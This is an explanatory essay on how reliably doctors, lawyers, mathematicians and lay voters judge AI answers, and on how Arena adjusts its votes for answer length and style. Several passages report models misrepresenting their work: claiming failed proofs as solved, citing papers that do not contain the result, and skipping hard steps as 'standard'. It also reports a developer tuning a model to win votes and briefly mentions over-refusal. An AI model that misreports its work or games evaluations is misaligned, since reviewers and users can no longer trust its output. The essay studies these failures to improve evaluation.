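Majority voting stops working when physicians make the same mistake. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. If three physicians vote on a wrong answer with such a citation, and each independently has a 65% chance of accepting it, the majority will accept it 72% of the time.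 The panel therefore does worse than a single physician.

If the experts hold different professional views, the majority verdict only shows which view was more common on the panel. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists think a chatbot should always say that it is an AI, and 40% think a referral to a professional is enough. A randomly chosen panel of three would side with the larger group 65% of the time, and the other 35% of the time it would give the same reply the opposite gold label. A bigger panel would make the result more predictable, but wouldn't show that the more popular view was right. Averaging the scores doesn't help either. If one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 and another gives it a 2, a reward model trained on the average learns to give it a 3, a score that neither of them gave.

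Each explanation is probably true of some judgments. The pathologists who contradicted themselves were making errors, because a person with a settled view should give the same verdict twice. The psychiatrist who gave almost every reply a 2 was applying a standard. Developers could show some answers to the same expert twice to measure how much of the disagreement is chance. They could also supply the missing facts about the patient and see whether the experts then agree.

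It would also help to separate questions that have a right answer from those that don't. More experts or a reference book can help settle a factual question, such as whether a dose is safe for a small child. Whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI is a policy decision, and a developer who takes a majority vote on it has made that decision without explaining it. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that keep the experts' separate ratings, but this requires enough experts per case to show a pattern. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had only two physicians, so most disputes were one against one.

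### What a rater has to check in a legal answer

Legal answers rely on authority, mainly statutes and earlier court decisions, so a rater can check them against those sources. If an answer cites a case, the rater needs to find out whether the case exists, whether the answer describes it accurately, whether it applies in the user's jurisdiction, and whether it is still good law, meaning no later decision or statute has overturned it.

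A citation can pass most of these checks and still mislead. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a US federal rule, Rule 4(a)(1)(A), for a 30-day limit. The rule does give people 30 days to appeal, but only in certain civil cases. They have 60 days if the federal government is a party.

The next example is invented, but it is based on a real error that Magesh, Surani and colleagues found in a commercial research tool (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). Someone has bought a building in California whose deed bans grocery stores, and asks a model whether they can open one there anyway. The model replies: "Probably. California courts can refuse to enforce this kind of restriction. In *Doo v. Packwood*, 265 Cal.App.2d 752 (1968), the court held that a ban on running a grocery store was inequitable and unenforceable."

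A lay rater who searches for the case will find that it exists, that the year and page number are right, and that it is about a ban on a grocery store. These checks make the answer more convincing, just as finding the pH of garlic did. If the rater opens the decision, they may find a passage about the ban being unenforceable and stop reading there.

A general lawyer would know that this passage describes the trial court's decision. The appeal court reversed that decision, so the case supports the opposite of what the answer claims. Finding this out requires a careful reading of the case but no special knowledge of property law. A lawyer who was short of time and only confirmed that the citation was genuine would miss it.

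A specialist in California property law might doubt the answer before reading the cited case, because courts generally enforce such restrictions. They would also notice what the answer leaves out, such as who has the right to enforce the ban and whether the neighbourhood has changed too much for a court to still uphold it. If the buyer has a good argument on one of these points, "probably" could be right even though the citation is wrong, and only the specialist could tell.

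### Lay preference for AI legal advice

Laypeople may prefer an AI's legal advice to a lawyer's when they don't know which is which. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, collected answers from UK lawyers and ChatGPT-4o to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Participants read each question with one of the two answers and rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on it.

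The 50 people who didn't know the source gave the AI's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Another 50 who did know rated them about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. When the researchers repeated the first test with 78 new people, the AI's answers again scored higher, but by a smaller margin, 7.08 to 6.82. In a final experiment, 110 people tried to tell the AI's answers from the lawyers'. Given one answer from each source, they would have ranked the two correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

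One question shows what these ratings can miss. A user said that their father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted this name, and explained what the section prohibited and how the father might defend himself. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to a different law, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained the offence under that act. The lawyer also pointed out that the user hadn't made clear what the father was driving. A layperson could mistake this more careful answer for an uncertain one. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that building an answer on the user's mistaken legal premise is probably the most likely and most worrying error for people without a lawyer.

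Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether either set of answers was accurate, so the participants' preference was not necessarily a mistake. The lawyers were also unpaid and had to write much shorter advice than they normally would. The AI's answers were even shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, but used more difficult language. The researchers suggest people may have taken difficult language as a sign of quality, though they didn't test this.

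### Errors in legal research tools

Lawyers can use specialised tools that look up legal documents before answering, and some companies had claimed that these tools didn't invent anything. Magesh and colleagues tested three of them in spring 2024 on just over 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more room for errors and made them slower to check.

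Some of the errors would be obvious to any lawyer. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which is impossible. Others were harder to spot. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real case about it, but in that case the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down. Magesh and colleagues consider errors like this potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because the reader has to open the source and understand it to notice them.

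These error rates are out of date, since the companies have updated their products. More recent figures mostly concern general chatbots and invented citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), researchers had models write documents like those in which courts had found invented cases, and collected over 8,000 case citations. The newer models cited more cases per document, so a checker would have more work even at the same error rate. The researchers counted a citation as invented only if the case didn't exist or had the wrong name, so they would not have counted the *Doo* citation.

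Invented citations also keep reaching the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count shows that many people who file legal documents, some of them lawyers, don't check the citations or don't check them well. It is not an error rate, because more people now use these tools and courts have learned to look for the problem. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* notes that filings by prominent law firms still contained hallucinations in April 2026.

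### Where raters judge well

Experts can agree well when they have clear criteria and a document to check against. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth person relabel 48 of their answers, using only the written instructions and without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels matched 85.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77, about twice that of the HealthBench physicians. The legal labellers had to decide whether a source supported a statement, which anyone with legal training can look up, while the physicians had to judge whether advice was good enough for someone they had never met.

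Generalists may also do better than the earlier sections suggest. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less when they judged answers in their own specialty. But the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had rated, so they could have missed a real difference. A general lawyer would have caught the *Doo* error just by reading the case.

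Laypeople sometimes recognise bad medical advice. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people judge chatbots' medical advice, participants largely agreed with accurate answers. They were very sceptical of inaccurate advice in some scenarios, but many accepted it in others. Lay approval does less harm when most answers are good. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports that clinicians generally found no major harmful errors in the AI answers they checked, though they found occasional inaccuracies.

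Laypeople are also the best judges of whether they understand an answer. A physician who already knows what subcutaneous emphysema is would find it hard to judge that for them. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants rated their understanding at 3.97 out of 5 for the doctors' answers and 4.58 for the accurate AI answers.

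## Judging advanced mathematical proofs

Mathematicians mostly agree on what makes a proof correct, whereas physicians can disagree about an answer because they hold different professional views. When two mathematicians reach different verdicts on a proof, it is usually because one of them missed an error. Errors are easy to miss because checking a proof takes far more work than checking a numerical answer.

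If a problem asks for a number, anyone who has the right answer can mark a response in seconds, and so can a program. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 800 final answers, and its marks matched those of human experts on 98.9% of them. To mark a proof, however, a rater has to check every step, because one false step can invalidate pages of correct work that depend on it.

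A correct final answer can also come from an invalid argument. In one of Luong and colleagues' problems, the task is to find all the functions that meet certain conditions. A model assumed that the function was a straight line, found that 5x works, and concluded that this was the only solution. The answer is correct, but the model never ruled out other kinds of function, so an olympiad grader would give it few marks or none. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had judges read the full solutions behind correct final answers. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and OpenAI o3's by almost 30%.

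### A short proof with a gap

The following proof reads well but is wrong. The problem is to prove that if four positive numbers have sum S and product P, and 2S is at least P, then the sum of their squares is at least P.

1. The average of four positive numbers is never less than the fourth root of their product, so S ≥ 4∜P.
2. We know that 2S ≥ P. Substituting the result of step 1 gives 8∜P ≥ P, and therefore P ≤ 16.
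3. The rule in step 1 also applies to the squares of the four numbers, so the sum of the squares is at least 4√P.
4. Since P ≤ 16, we have 4√P ≥ P. The sum of the squares is therefore at least P.

The gap is in step 2. We know that 2S is at least 8∜P and at least P, but this doesn't tell us which of those two is larger. For example, the numbers 100, 1, 1 and 1 have a sum of 103 and a product of 100, so 2S is at least P, as the problem requires, but P is far above 16.

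The result is true, so a rater who tested it on a few sets of numbers would find that it held each time, and might trust the proof more. But the proof only works for products up to 16, and to object, the rater has to notice that larger products are missing. Those need a short separate argument. The sum of the squares is always at least S²/4, which here is at least P²/16, and that is more than P whenever P is above 16.

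Steps 1 and 2 come from a model's solution that Luong and colleagues reproduce, and steps 3 and 4 are a natural way to complete the argument. The human grader gave the original solution 0 out of 7. An automatic grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the substitution in step 2, even though it had a correct solution and marking guidelines for comparison.

Mathematicians often write "clearly" in place of routine steps. The proof above could say "clearly, 4√P ≥ P when P is at most 16", which takes a line of school algebra to confirm. It could also say "clearly, P ≤ 16", which would skip everything difficult in the proof. A rater who can't work out the skipped step can't tell whether it is routine or difficult.

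Dekoninck and colleagues therefore required their judges to mark a proof incorrect if it called a step trivial and it wasn't immediately obvious why. The judges had to assume that the model didn't know how to derive the step. This rule can penalize a correct proof for being brief, but the researchers had told the models in advance not to skip steps.

### How experts grade olympiad proofs

Much of the data on grading AI proofs comes from mathematical olympiads, competitions for school students that require full proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. Each of the four judges had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for one. The judges practised on three problems from the previous year, then two of them independently marked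 each solution out of 7, with partial credit for significant progress. The competition doesn't publish a marking scheme, so the researchers wrote one using an online community's solutions, which the judges had checked.

The judges also recorded the first serious mistake in each solution. The most common type was flawed logic, such as an unjustified step. Others were unproven assumptions, calculation errors, and strategies that could never have worked. One model, o3-mini, often described a step as trivial when the proof depended on it.

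The Open Proof Corpus is much larger. Its thirteen judges had olympiad experience like that of Petrov and colleagues' judges, and they marked 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. A proof counted as correct if it would have earned at least 5 of the 7 olympiad points, so judges could forgive a small calculation error or an omitted easy case.

Two judges graded about a tenth of these proofs and agreed 90.4% of the time. The judges accepted 43% of all the proofs. If that share was similar among the proofs with two judges, kappa was about 0.80, roughly twice that of the HealthBench physicians. Dekoninck and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented.

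The researchers estimate from the agreement rate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. This assumes that judges were as likely to reject a correct proof as to accept a wrong one. But overlooking an error only leads to accepting a wrong proof. If every disagreement had come from an overlooked error, each judge would have accepted about 9% of the wrong proofs. Both estimates assume that the judges made mistakes independently. When two judges overlook the same error, they agree, so the real false positive rate could be higher.

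These judges also worked under good conditions. They had official solutions for many of the problems, they could decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted, and for most of the project they saw a language model's list of possible issues. Most of the problems were at high-school level. A rater without these advantages would probably miss more.

Luong and colleagues collected another 1,000 solutions graded from 0 to 7. They report that olympiad graders usually give similar scores, but don't say how often their own graders agreed. Olympiad scores tend to cluster at the ends of the scale, with 5 to 7 points for an essentially correct solution and 0 to 2 for one that isn't.

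A proof that contains a false statement can still earn most of the marks. In one geometry solution, the model relied on a lemma, or intermediate result, that was false because it left out a condition. With the condition added, the lemma followed immediately, and the rest of the proof was complete. The human grader gave the proof 6 out of 7, while the automatic grader gave it 0. A grader therefore has to find the error and judge how hard it is to repair, which requires knowing how the proof should go.

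The way models write makes proofs harder to judge. Petrov and colleagues note that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, whereas the models almost always claimed that they had. In the Open Proof Corpus, models admitted failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote all but five of those 114. Models also cited irrelevant sources in some wrong proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 geometry problem in more than 15 solutions, often in proofs that weren't about geometry, and always where it seemed to be stuck.

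The models' scores in these tests are now out of date. The best model in *Proof or Bluff?* earned about 30% of the points, and no model from outside Google reached 25% on the harder of Luong and colleagues' two sets of proof problems. By mid-2026, AI systems were proving results that mathematicians had only just proved.

### Research problems and First Proof

An olympiad grader usually has a correct solution to compare the proof with, and hundreds of other people could do the same job. A research proof may take an approach nobody has seen before, and only a few specialists may be able to follow it.

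The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes it as an independent assessment on novel mathematics, though the project accepts unrestricted donations from AI companies. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research in February 2026 (*First Proof*, 2026) and withheld the answers for about a week. Anyone could try the questions, and the organisers did not grade the attempts.

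OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company said after feedback from experts that at least five were likely correct. OpenAI, which has research mathematicians on its staff, had also been confident about another proof, but experts had by then found an error in it. They were still reviewing several more.

The organisers had the second batch graded formally. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and obtained 39 solutions. The systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three that university teams had built on publicly available models. Thirty specialists, three for each problem, graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least two of them read each solution, and they chose from four verdicts: essentially flawless,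 minor revisions, major revisions, and reject.

Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to count an error as minor if they would trust another expert in the field's correction without reading it. The olympiad grader made a similar judgment about the false lemma, but few people understand the problems these referees were judging.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For a problem about equations with random noise, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. These results are from June 2026, and models have improved since.

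The referees often found that the solutions worked through routine parts meticulously but passed quickly over the hardest steps. A rater who checked a few passages at random would therefore mostly see careful work. Some solutions claimed that a key step followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result they were cited for.

Two of the solutions show why an unexplained step is hard to judge. In one, a referee thought a step was unclear, but it followed immediately from a textbook formula. In the other, the system presented two important lemmas as consequences of published work. The referees couldn't find either lemma in the cited papers and constructed a counterexample to one of the lemmas. All three referees rejected the solution, although other parts of it were correct.

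Specialists also noticed problems unrelated to correctness. Three systems solved a problem about a type of Möbius band, a strip of paper with a half twist, by adapting a recent paper by the mathematician Richard Schwartz. One of them reused his terminology and labels without citing him. The organisers thought a journal would probably have immediately rejected such a solution from a human author. It still passed under First Proof's rules, because referees could not rate a correct and comprehensible proof lower than "minor revisions".

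Producing the proofs was much easier than finding people to check them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted all ten problems for $117. The organisers needed several rounds of invitations to find three qualified referees for each problem, and brought them together for a two-day meeting.

### Errors in the answer key

Raters can avoid most of this work when questions have a short final answer, but only if the answer key is right. The experts who write the keys also make mistakes, as the disputed questions in GPQA suggested.

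The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions with short answers. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Epoch's AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch said that a human review and corrected scores would follow, and in June it released a second version of Tier 4, one of the set's four tiers.

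If the answer key is wrong, a marker who follows it will reject correct answers and may accept an incorrect one. Comparing more answers with the same key can't reveal the error. When several strong models independently reach the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may be wrong. The models could also share a mistake, so someone still has to work through the problem.

To guard against errors of this kind, First Proof's organisers had a second expert check each human solution before they ran the AI systems, and the solutions' writers revised some of them as a result. Dekoninck and colleagues let judges report errors in the problem or the official solution, so that the researchers could remove those cases from the data.

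### What a formal proof checker guarantees

A formal proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof. The best known is Lean, in which the author writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language similar to computer code. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a small core program, called the kernel, then checks the proof against the stated theorem. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, the basic assumptions of Lean's mathematical library. The check doesn't depend on how convincing the proof sounds or whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

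Lean would have rejected the flawed proof about the four numbers at step 2, because every step needs a valid rule and none leads from "2S is at least 8∜P" and "2S is at least P" to "8∜P is at least P". Writing "clearly" would not have helped. Lean can fill in some routine steps automatically, but its kernel still has to check the result.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. Suppose whoever translated the problem about the four numbers added the assumption that their product is at most 16. Steps 3 and 4 would then be a complete proof, and Lean would accept it. The theorem would be true, but easier to prove than the original. A rater who only saw that Lean had accepted the proof would not know that the problem had changed.

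A translation can go wrong in less visible ways. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A statement that looks right to a mathematician may therefore mean something different in Lean. An author can also include assumptions that contradict each other, such as that four numbers are all positive and that their sum is zero. No such numbers exist, so any conclusion about them follows, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

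People therefore have to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions. This is usually much less work than reading the whole proof, but it requires someone who knows both the subject and Lean. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists a project on the Crouzeix conjecture, a problem about matrices, that includes a Lean version and an audit of the axioms. The result is still described as a candidate proof awaiting formal peer review.

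In 2025, writing proofs in Lean was still a major obstacle for models. Dekoninck and colleagues tested them on problems from the Putnam, a US competition for undergraduates. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% in ordinary language, while the best publicly available model for formal proofs solved less than 19%. By August 2026, OpenAI was publishing Lean proofs alongside a 249-page manuscript of new results, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Each of the ten problems had been open for at least a decade.

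The Lean proofs didn't show how original the results were. Scientific American reported that the key step in one of them combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary." Only people who knew the earlier work could recognise where the ideas came from, as with Schwartz's paper.

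## Length and formatting as signs of quality

The proof checker Lean verifies a proof regardless of how it looks, but most answers have no such checker. Human raters see an answer's length and layout before they read it, and both are often accurate signs of quality.

A longer answer can help more people because it covers more cases. If someone asks why their houseplant's leaves are turning yellow, "You are probably watering it too much" is a good guess. A longer answer could add that bone-dry soil means too little water, and that new leaves that turn yellow between green veins may lack iron. It can also show its reasoning, which gives the rater something to check. Layout helps too, since numbered steps are easier to follow than a paragraph while tending a plant.

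### When length stops being a good cue

On a gardening forum, length is also a sign of effort. Someone who writes 600 words about yellow leaves has usually thought about the problem. A model can write 600 words as easily as 60, so a rater can't infer effort from the length of its answer.

A difference in length is more informative when both answers come from the same writer. If a model that usually writes 100 words writes 300, the question probably required a longer answer. If one model always writes 300 words and another always writes 100, the difference may only be habit. Visitors to Arena compare answers from two different models, so habit may explain much of the difference in length they see.

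Extra text also gives a model more chances to be wrong. If each claim in an answer is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with five claims is entirely correct 77% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims only 36% of the time. A rater who can't spot the errors notices only the benefit of the extra text.

Length can also become a less reliable sign of quality over time, because models trained on ratings tend to write longer answers whether or not those answers are right.

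### How Arena separates style from substance

In the summer of 2024, votes on Arena put GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models then available. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined comparisons between the two models to find out why. It found that GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused too many requests.

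LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tried to measure how much length and layout mattered. Its method, which it called style control, appears in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The ordinary Arena ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. Style control adds four terms:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

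Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The four z values are the differences between their answers in length, headers, lists and bold text, and each γ is the weight of one of those differences.

LMSYS divided the difference between two answers on each feature by their total. For length, this gives (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS then rescaled the four features to make their weights comparable.

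A logistic regression then finds the strengths and weights that best fit all the votes together. It can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because the same models meet many times, with a different gap in length each time. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, the weight on length goes up. Ranking the models by strength (β) alone then estimates which one people would choose if both answers had the same length and layout.

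The weight on length was 0.249. One unit of length is best read as one standard deviation, which is roughly an ordinary difference in length between two answers. If models A and B are equally strong and their answers have the same layout, but A's answer is one unit longer, A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or 56%. If it is two units longer, the chance is 62%. The weights for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, so one more unit of any of these raises the chance of winning from 50% to less than 51%.

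These weights changed the ranking a good deal, because many models were close together.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for layout | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

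On difficult questions, style control moved GPT-4o mini from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to joint first. It did not adjust for Claude's refusals, so Claude may still have lost some votes because of them.

The data company Scale AI found a similar preference for length among registered users of its chat application, 89% of whom had a college degree. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on their votes. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users could also declare a tie. When Scale AI controlled for length, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth. When it controlled for layout alone, OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth. Most of the questions needed no more than a school or undergraduate education, so the preference for long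 answers isn't limited to subjects people can't judge.

Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the ranking without style control the default for search in August 2025, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This implies that style control was already the default for chat. In March 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles. In May it started counting votes from these battles in its leaderboards, and added two more terms to the formula for them. One corrects for a tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage for models made by the same company as the model the user had been talking to.

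### Why style control can subtract too much

The weight on length measures how much more often people vote for longer answers, whatever their reason. If longer answers are more useful, the weight reflects some of that usefulness, and style control then removes credit for it from the models' scores.

Suppose model L writes answers one unit longer than model S, and they meet in 1,000 battles. In 120 of these, L's extra text covers something the user needs and S leaves out, so the user picks L. In the other 880, the answers are equally useful and the votes split evenly, so L wins another 440, for a total of 560, or 56%. If battles between other models follow the same pattern, the weight on length will be about 0.25. With that weight, a model whose answers are one unit longer than its rival's should win 56% of the time even if it is no better. Style control therefore ranks L and S as equal, although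 L was better in 120 battles and worse in none.

Now suppose the extra text is padding, and in the same 120 battles the user picks L because it looks more thorough. L again wins 560 battles, and style control again ranks the models as equal, this time correctly. The votes and lengths are identical in the two cases, so nobody can tell from them alone whether the extra text is padding.

LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps may be both longer and better. Its results also show that the weight on one feature can include the effect of another. When LMSYS controlled only for layout, the weight on lists was 0.111. When it also controlled for length, the weight on lists dropped to 0.031, because answers with more lists are usually longer. The weight on length could likewise include the effect of correctness or completeness,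 which LMSYS didn't measure.

Scale AI found that its users tended to favour the answer that took longer to load, though they presumably don't enjoy waiting. The company suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more thought, or that something it didn't measure explains the pattern.

Sometimes the style is what the user asked for. A later version of Arena's style control also corrected for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some people had asked the chatbot to insult them. Correcting for tone would penalize a model for following such requests well.

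Style control can also subtract too little. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, voters' dislike of the content will hide some of their liking for length. Still, if part of the weight on style is bias and the rest is usefulness, the right ranking is somewhere between the plain one and the controlled one, which is a good reason to publish both.

### Which qualities predict a vote?

Another approach is to score the qualities that length might stand in for. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, did this for questions that need a detailed explanation. They assembled 1.3 million pairs of answers to about 300,000 questions, with a human preference for each pair.

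Most of these preferences come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and the rest come from Arena and from the experts and crowdworkers whose judgments Xu and colleagues studied. For the Reddit and Stack Exchange votes, the researchers followed an earlier dataset and treated a comment as preferred if it was posted later than another comment but had a higher score, despite having less time to collect votes. Jahan and colleagues used a language model to remove questions that asked for personal advice, a single fact or a piece of code.

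They then scored the answers on nine qualities and fitted a logistic regression to a sample of 5,074 pairs. The weights show how a higher score on each quality affected an answer's chance of winning.

| Quality | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | how logically the answer is organised | 0.59 |
| Completeness | whether it addresses everything the user asked | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | how densely it packs information | 0.17 |
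| Use of examples | whether it gives a concrete example | 0.12 |
| Fluency | how clearly it communicates | 0.09 |
| Factuality | whether its claims are accurate | 0.05 |
| Specificity | how precise and deep the explanation is | 0.04 |
| Grammar | whether the grammar is correct | −0.04 |
| Relevance | whether it directly addresses the question | −0.31 |

This simple formula predicted 68% of the human choices in the test data. GPT-4o, which read the answers, predicted 69%. Both results are close to the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters, though those raters judged different answers.

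The weight on factuality is strikingly small. The researchers put most of the scores on a scale from 1 to 5. If the weights apply directly to that scale, an answer with the highest factuality score would beat an otherwise identical answer with the lowest only 55% of the time. One extra point for coherence would give an answer a 64% chance of winning.

Voters may have missed the errors, as lay raters often do. But an automatic tool scored factuality, and if its scores were inaccurate, the weight on factuality would be too low even if voters cared a great deal about the truth. Jahan and colleagues suggest that relevance got a negative weight because long, overly detailed answers scored well on it but put voters off. Relevant answers may also usually be coherent and complete, and when qualities overlap this much, a regression can give one of them a negative weight even though people like it.

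The nine qualities don't include length. Completeness is the closest, since an answer usually needs more words to address everything in a question. Its large weight fits the idea that people have a good reason to prefer longer answers. The positive weight on conciseness is consistent with this, because an answer can be both dense and long. About 70% of the sample also came from forums, where length is probably a better sign of effort than it is in a chatbot's answer.

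The study directly tested whether LLM judges favor longer answers. GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 pairs and picked the longer answer in 248 of them (59%). The share was 57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54% for Llama 4 Scout. This suggests that GPT-4o and Gemini favor length more than people do, but the counts alone don't prove it. If people had chosen the shorter answer in 59% of all the pairs, a judge that disagreed with them at random would have produced the same result as GPT-4o.

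Jahan and colleagues consider their formula free of this bias because it doesn't use length. But language models supplied the scores for coherence and completeness, and could have scored longer answers higher.

### Changing one feature at a time

The surest way to find out whether a feature affects people's choices is to change only that feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applies this method to preference models (reward models and LLM judges), using pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as length, structure, jargon or vagueness. Researchers can show the same pair to people and to a reward model to see where their choices differ.

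A language model makes the changes in two steps. For vagueness, it is first told to make an answer more general, touching on many aspects of the subject without going into detail. It is then told to make the answer precise again by going deeper into the most relevant aspect, at roughly the same length. For jargon, the second step replaces technical terms with everyday language. Because a model has rewritten both versions, a rater is less likely to prefer one just because the rewriting made it smoother.

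For the question about yellow leaves, the vague version might read: "Yellow leaves can have many causes, including water, light, nutrients, pests and temperature. Review each of these factors in turn and adjust the plant's care accordingly." The precise one might read: "Push a finger into the soil. If it is still wet a week after watering, the roots are probably short of air, so water less often." Both have 26 words. The vague version mentions more causes and may look more complete, but only the precise one tells the reader what to do. If a reward model preferred the vague version and people didn't, length could not explain the difference.

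Length is harder to isolate because adding words to an answer either pads it or changes its content. An experiment with padded answers can show whether people fall for padding, but not how much of the success of long answers on Arena comes from it. Measuring that would require checking what the extra text in real answers contributes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials on length and layout.

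### Llama 4 Maverick

Once developers know which styles win votes, they can build a model that uses those styles. Arena scores are valuable enough to make this worthwhile. In April 2025, Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were using the scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

Earlier that month, Meta had released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. But the version on Arena's leaderboard was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". After people asked about it, Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of that version's battles. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change its rules.

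Arena's analysis suggests that the customization may have raised the experimental Maverick's ranking partly through tone and emojis. When the site controlled for these as well as for length and layout, Maverick fell in the ranking, as did xAI's Grok-3, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. As with length, some of that advantage may have been deserved, because people can reasonably prefer a friendly answer.

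Even if voters were right to like the experimental version, its score was misleading, because a company that chose Maverick for its rank and then downloaded it would have got a different model. Style control wouldn't have solved this, since it only adjusts the score of the model that people voted on.

Arena has since tightened its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a developer that wants a score for a model just before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

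Developers can still test several unreleased versions anonymously, see their scores and choose which to publish. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on a version before sharing its results, unless the developer withdraws it first. Suppose two versions are equally good, but against evenly matched opponents one wins 56% of its battles because of its style and the other wins 50%. With 1,000 votes each, the developer would probably notice the difference and publish the more popular version. Style control would remove the advantage if it came from longer answers, but not if it came from a feature that Arena doesn't measure.

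## Confidence, technical language and citations as signs of quality

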